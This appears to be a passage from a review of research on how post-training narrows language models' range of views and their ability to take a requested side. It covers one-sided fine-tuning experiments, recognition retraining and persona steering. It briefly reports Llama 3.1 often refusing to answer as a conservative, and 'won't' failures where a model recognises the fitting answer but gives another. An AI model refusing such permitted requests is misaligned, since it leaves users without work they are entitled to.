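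The study could not calculate these three measures for people because each thread had only one human comment at the chosen point. Its comparisons of models with people include MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a collection of model comments resembles a collection of human ones. Base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 and assistants 0.41 to 0.90. But MAUVE pools one comment from each of the 1,024 threads, so it mostly reflects variety between threads. A high score therefore does not show that eight model comments on one thread vary as much as comments from eight people would.

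Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model. If a model matched people, its own comments and people's should have about the same perplexity. For the Qwen3-14B assistant, perplexity was 3.3 for its own comments and 86.0 for people's, which suggests a very narrow distribution. For the base models, perplexity was 22% to 61% higher for their own comments than for people's, so their comments may be somewhat too varied. Alternatively, some of the Reddit threads may have been in their training data, which would lower the perplexity of the human comments.

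A travel-planning test compared the models with people more directly. Each simulated user had a private list of preferences, such as outdoor seating. People expressed an average of 0.9 preferences per message, base models 0.9 to 1.2, and assistants 2.8 to 6.6. When the other speaker asked how they were, the person and a base model each replied that they were doing well, while an assistant asked for places with outdoor seating.

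The tandem systems kept much of the base models' variety on Reddit, but less than Kang and colleagues' term "near-base" suggests. When Mistral wrote the candidates, the Vendi score was 5.44, closer to the Mistral assistant's 5.08 than to the base model's 6.20. With Qwen3-14B in both roles, the system kept about three quarters of the difference between base model and assistant. When the Qwen3-14B assistant both wrote the candidates and chose among them, the score fell to 3.11, so the variety came from the base model. Tandem systems therefore use a base model's variety and do not show that an assistant still has it. They are also impossible to build for the many commercial models whose developers do not release the base version.

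## Can a model still express the view it was trained away from?

Most of the tests so far let the model choose its answer. But a model that never offers a particular view unprompted may still argue for it well when a user asks. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models toward one side of a disagreement and measured how they answered by default and how they could answer when told to take a side.

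Default collapse is different from steerability loss. In default collapse, a model's answers to neutral prompts concentrate on one perspective. In steerability loss, instructions to take another perspective stop working. Suppose an assistant recommends meat dishes to everyone who asks for a recipe. If it switches to vegan dishes when a user mentions being vegan, it has a narrow default but is still steerable. If it keeps recommending meat, it has lost steerability too. The assistant would answer a neutral prompt the same way in both cases, so a narrow default doesn't prove that a model can no longer express other views.

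In these tests, the prompt states a principle, such as putting individual autonomy first, and the model has to work out which answer fits rather than repeat one it was given.

### Training toward one side

The questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 that GPT-4 wrote and students checked. Each is an everyday choice between two actions, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving the itinerary open. The set covers six cultural dimensions described by the psychologist Geert Hofstede, including individualism versus collectivism, and tolerance of uncertainty versus a wish for structure.

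Dierking and colleagues trained a separate copy of a model toward each end of each dimension, for 12 runs per setup. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4; DPO on GPT-4.1 mini; and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They trained on 1,417 questions and tested on the other 1,536, which included every question about work or family.

They gave each saved copy of a model three multiple-choice tests:

- **Default:** the prompt names no view. The score is the share of questions on which the model favours the side it was trained toward.
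- **Steering:** the prompt states one side's principle and orders the model to follow it, even against its own preference. A question counts only if the model follows both sides' principles when told to.
- **Recognition:** the prompt states a principle and asks which answer fits it better, adding that the question is not about the model's own preference. A question counts only if the model is right for both sides.

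A model that gives the same answer regardless of the principle scores 0% on steering and recognition, while one that guesses independently each time scores 25%.

The researchers also removed the answer options and had the models explain their view in a few sentences, which an AI judge rated from 1 to 7. The table shows the ratings for Llama 3.1 during SFT. A 4 is balanced, and a 7 means full support for the trained side in the default column and for the requested side in the last column.

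| Training updates | Steerable, multiple choice | Default, free-form | Told to take the opposing side, free-form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 4.00 | 6.28 |
| 48 | 27% | 5.54 | 5.94 |
| 1,314 | 0.7% | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| End of training | 0.9% | 6.09 | 5.12 |

The default had moved most of the way after forty-eight updates, about a tenth of the first pass through the training questions. In multiple choice, all three models chose the trained side on nearly every test question early in that pass. Llama's steerability fell more slowly but was almost zero by the end. The results were nearly the same for work and family questions, so the models had learned a general preference, not just answers on particular topics.

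The models could still take the opposing side for much longer in free-form answers than in multiple-choice ones. After 1,314 updates, Llama picked the trained side on almost every multiple-choice question under both instructions. But when it was told to take the opposing side in a free-form answer, it still leaned that way on average (4.89). By the end of training, this lean was about half its original size. GPT-4.1 mini's lean in free-form answers declined only at the last two checkpoints.

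### Stronger and weaker training

The DPO runs show most clearly that a model can have a narrow default and still be steerable. GPT-4.1 mini's default collapsed almost completely at every strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model (β in the formulas above, though Dierking and colleagues use β for its inverse). With a penalty of 2, the model still followed both instructions on more than 80% of questions, but with a penalty of 0.05 it did so on fewer than 25%, a difference that testing only the defaults would have missed.

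The results for RLHF were less consistent. In multiple choice, Llama's steerability fell as training went on, and it fell faster under a weaker penalty. In free-form answers, longer training also reduced steerability, but a weaker penalty did not make the decline worse. The average score for following either instruction ended at 4.31 with a penalty of 0.1 and 5.38 with a penalty of 0.001. The multiple-choice scores are also less reliable for RLHF, because they compare only the probabilities of the letters A and B. With a penalty of 0.1, the two letters together had only 13% of the model's probability, so the model would rarely have written either one.

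Disagreement among raters did little to preserve the minority view unless the raters were almost evenly split. The researchers reversed the preferred answer on 25% of the training questions, then ran RLHF with the weakest penalty. Llama favoured the majority side on 93% of test questions, about the same as with unanimous labels (92%). With 45% reversed, it favoured the majority side on 70%. The reward model had learned which side was usually preferred and favoured it on almost every question, including those labelled the other way.

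### "Can't" or "won't"

A model that fails to follow an instruction may be unable to identify the answer that fits it, or may identify that answer and still give the other one. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures and use the recognition test to tell them apart. The failure is a "won't" if the model recognizes the matching answers but does not give them when told to.

Most failures were classified as "can't". As Llama's steerability fell from 88% to 0.9% during SFT, its recognition of matching answers fell from 76% to 11%. By the end, there were few questions (about a tenth) where it recognized the matching answers but failed to follow the instructions.

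However, failing the recognition test doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. Llama scored 11%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it was mostly choosing the same answer for both principles. A habit of choosing the trained answer whenever two options appear would produce this result. Such a habit fits neither label well, and it would also explain why the model could still argue for the other side in its own words.

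Steering also does not always require recognition. Before training, Llama followed both instructions on 88% of questions but recognized both answers on 76%. It must have followed both instructions on at least half of the questions where it did not recognize both answers.

The gap was wider when the researchers repeated the SFT experiment with Pew survey questions on which two groups hold opposing majority views. The groups were very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans for the political questions, and atheists and Protestants for the religious ones.

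| Llama 3.1 | Politics: recognized | Politics: steerable | Religion: recognized | Religion: steerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13% | 46% | 14% | 42% |
| After one-sided SFT | 33% | 31% | 19% | 32% |
| After recognition training | 64% | 66% | 78% | 78% |

On the religious and political questions, one-sided training lowered steerability while recognition rose. So although recognition and steerability were linked on the cultural-value questions, one does not generally require the other. The religious results are based on only 50 test questions, but the political results are based on 374.

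### Recovery or relearning?

Dierking and colleagues then trained the 12 collapsed Llama models only on recognition questions, with the correct answers for both sides. None of these examples included an instruction to adopt a view.

| Llama 3.1, cultural values | Before one-sided training | After it | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Steerable | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
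| Favours the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |

The models became steerable again and mostly kept their new default. In ten of the 12 models, the default stayed on the trained side for at least 92% of questions. The main exception was the model trained toward short-term thinking, where that share fell to 35%. Free-form answers also recovered, to an average of 6.63 for instructions in either direction. However, 13% of the answers were unusable, and one model produced valid answers only 21% of the time.

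Several results suggest that the second round of training recovered an ability the models still had. Steerability returned after a small number of updates, and it extended to free-form writing and to work and family questions that appeared in neither round. The collapsed models could also still argue for the opposing side to some extent, so they had not forgotten its views.

Other results point to new learning. The recognition examples showed the models which answers belong to each side, in prompts worded much like the steering prompts. The models also ended up better than they had been at the start, especially on the political questions, where recognition rose from 13% before any training to 64%. Gains beyond the starting level cannot be a restored ability. The experiment also did not include an untrained Llama given the same recognition examples, a comparison needed to interpret a fast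 recovery.

One-sided training seems to have left much of the models' knowledge about both sides in place but broken the link between a stated principle and the choice of an answer. Recognition training probably both restored that link and strengthened it. This is better evidence of retained ability than fine-tuning on survey answers, because the models recovered a behaviour that the new examples did not demonstrate.

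### Do ordinary assistants lose steerability?

To isolate the effect, Dierking and colleagues trained their models on hundreds of questions that all favour one side of one value. Developers do not normally train assistants this way, and the researchers do not present their models as typical. The tasks offered two options, and each configuration had a single training run. The experiment also did not match any human distribution of answers, so a model that was steerable in these tests might still be far from the mix of views in a population.

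Deployed models follow explicit political instructions much better than the collapsed models did. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec et al., 2026) tested seven deployed models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a 70-item political questionnaire, both under 12 ideological personas and with no persona. The persona explained 88% of the variation in economic answers and 93% in social answers, while the choice of model explained less than 3% of either. On a scale from 0 (authority) to 100 (liberty), the strongest authoritarian persona lowered the average score from about 56 to 6.

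The high percentages partly reflect the design, because the personas covered the whole political range. The questionnaire also forced the models to choose one of five labels, which can make a hesitant answer look like a firm one. Even so, a model that had lost the ability to take a side would have stayed near its default.

Measuring steerability by how far a model's answers move can mislead, because the distance depends on where the model started. In the same data, strong right-wing economic personas moved the models farther than strong left-wing ones (52 points against 38), but most of the models started on the left and had less room to move in that direction. The left-wing personas brought them closer to the intended extreme (7.9 points away, compared with 11.5). More forceful wording did not always have a stronger effect. Five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers under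 the most radical left-wing persona than under a milder version.

In open-ended answers, models also move in the requested direction. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, dilemmas such as security against personal freedom, and compared their neutral answers with answers written in the role of someone on either side. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, support for the value was highest when the role favoured it, lower with no role and lowest when the role opposed it. This test is lenient, since even a small shift in the right direction passes. Support for some values also resisted prompts that framed them negatively. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, likewise found that models respond unevenly when told to express a value more or less strongly.

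A model that favors neither option by default can still be easier to push toward one than the other. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) reports a significant difference of this kind in 44% of the medical triage cases in which models had no clear preference. When models did have a preference, they were usually easier to push further toward it than away from it, but there were exceptions even among strong preferences.

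Small models sometimes shift in the opposite direction from their instructions. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), every model became more right-wing and authoritarian when told to. But when told to be left-libertarian, three models of about 7 billion parameters moved right on economics, while all models with at least 70 billion moved left.

Models are worse at playing selfish and malicious characters than good ones. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had models play 800 fictional characters and scored how well each answer fitted the character's traits. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good people, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Models often replaced scheming with open aggression. Yi and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which is plausible because the models did worst on traits such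 as "deceitful" and "manipulative". But they tested no base models, and a manipulative character may be harder to write than a kind one.

### Comparisons with base models

Testing whether ordinary post-training reduces steerability requires comparing assistants with their own base models, which Sorensen and colleagues did before applying Spectrum Tuning. Their tests used examples instead of instructions. A model might see several of one person's survey answers and then predict the next. Across three model families, the assistants were significantly less accurate than their base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in seven. On eight tests of general ability, post-training helped in eight of 24 comparisons and hurt in two, so the assistants had not become worse at learning from examples in general.

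Post-training only slightly reduced Gemma 3's accuracy at predicting individual answers to the World Values Survey, but it left the model giving far too little probability to the answers it did not pick. Accuracy fell from 42.1% to 40.4%. Average log loss, which is higher when a model gives less probability to the answers people chose, rose from 1.50 to 4.10. The typical (geometric mean) probability of the real answer therefore fell from about 22% to under 2%.

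Refusals are harder to interpret. In *When Models Refuse*, Kabir (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B often refused to answer as a conservative, while Gemma 2 9B usually complied. Kabir looked for political features, which are patterns of internal activity linked to particular concepts, and found about seven times as many active per statement in Gemma as in Llama. Disabling a small set of them made Gemma refuse more often. Kabir concludes that a model that seems unwilling to answer can in fact be unable to.

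This shows that Gemma needs those features, but not that Llama refuses because it lacks them. The feature counts come from a different analysis tool for each model, and Llama's tool was built for its base version. Safety training could also have taught Llama to refuse whether or not it has those features.

*The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues the opposite, that an assistant keeps its partisan structure and merely stops expressing it. The researchers added the same partisan signal to the internal activity of a base model and the assistant trained from it. The base model wrote partisan text, while the assistant stayed balanced, even though an internal partisanship score shifted by the same amount in both. But that shift depends only on the added signal and the direction used for scoring, so it would be the same in a model that had lost its partisan knowledge. The experiment does show that the assistant's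 balanced default can withstand an intervention that changes the base model's writing.

### Setting the mix of views during training

Recognition training restores a view on request but leaves the default narrow. To change the default itself, Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching. The developer chooses how often each view should appear, and training adds a penalty, with weight λ, when the model's views depart from that target. In the ideal result, the share of view s is

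p(s) ∝ p_reward(s)^(1−w) · q(s)^w, with w = λ / (λ + β)

Here p_reward(s) is the share that ordinary reward training would give the view, q(s) is the target, and β is again the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose reward training would produce one view 99% of the time and the target is an even split. If λ and β are equal, w is 0.5 and the odds fall from 99:1 to about 10:1. If λ is 100 times β, as in the experiments, the shares are about 51% and 49%.

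The method changes how often each view appears but, in the ideal case, leaves the distribution of answers within each view unchanged. If reward training has made every argument for individualism sound alike, those arguments will still sound alike after the method is applied. It therefore addresses a collapse of opinions, but not the repetition of stories or metaphors.

One AI judge decides which prompts concern the chosen value, and another places the model's answers on the seven-point scale. Training then compares the target with the mix of answers across all relevant prompts, because estimating a mix for each prompt would take too many samples. A model could meet this target by always taking one side on some questions and the other side on the rest, so that everyone who asked the same question would get the same view. Dierking and colleagues consider the overall mix the more natural aim,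 but matching it does not guarantee varied answers when one prompt is sampled repeatedly.

Two runs on a Llama 3 model tested the method, each rewarding one side of one value while keeping a second value close to a two-sided target. In one run, the default probability of the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97%, while the KL divergence from the target on the second value fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the other run, the rewarded side rose from 82% to 91% and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67. Many questions in that run involved both values, so the reward partly conflicted with the target.

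The mix of views moved toward the target but did not reach it, according to the same judge that guided the training. The researchers chose the targets themselves and gave no weight to neutral answers, which real people often give. A developer could use survey results as the target instead. The researchers did not test whether the models became easier to steer.
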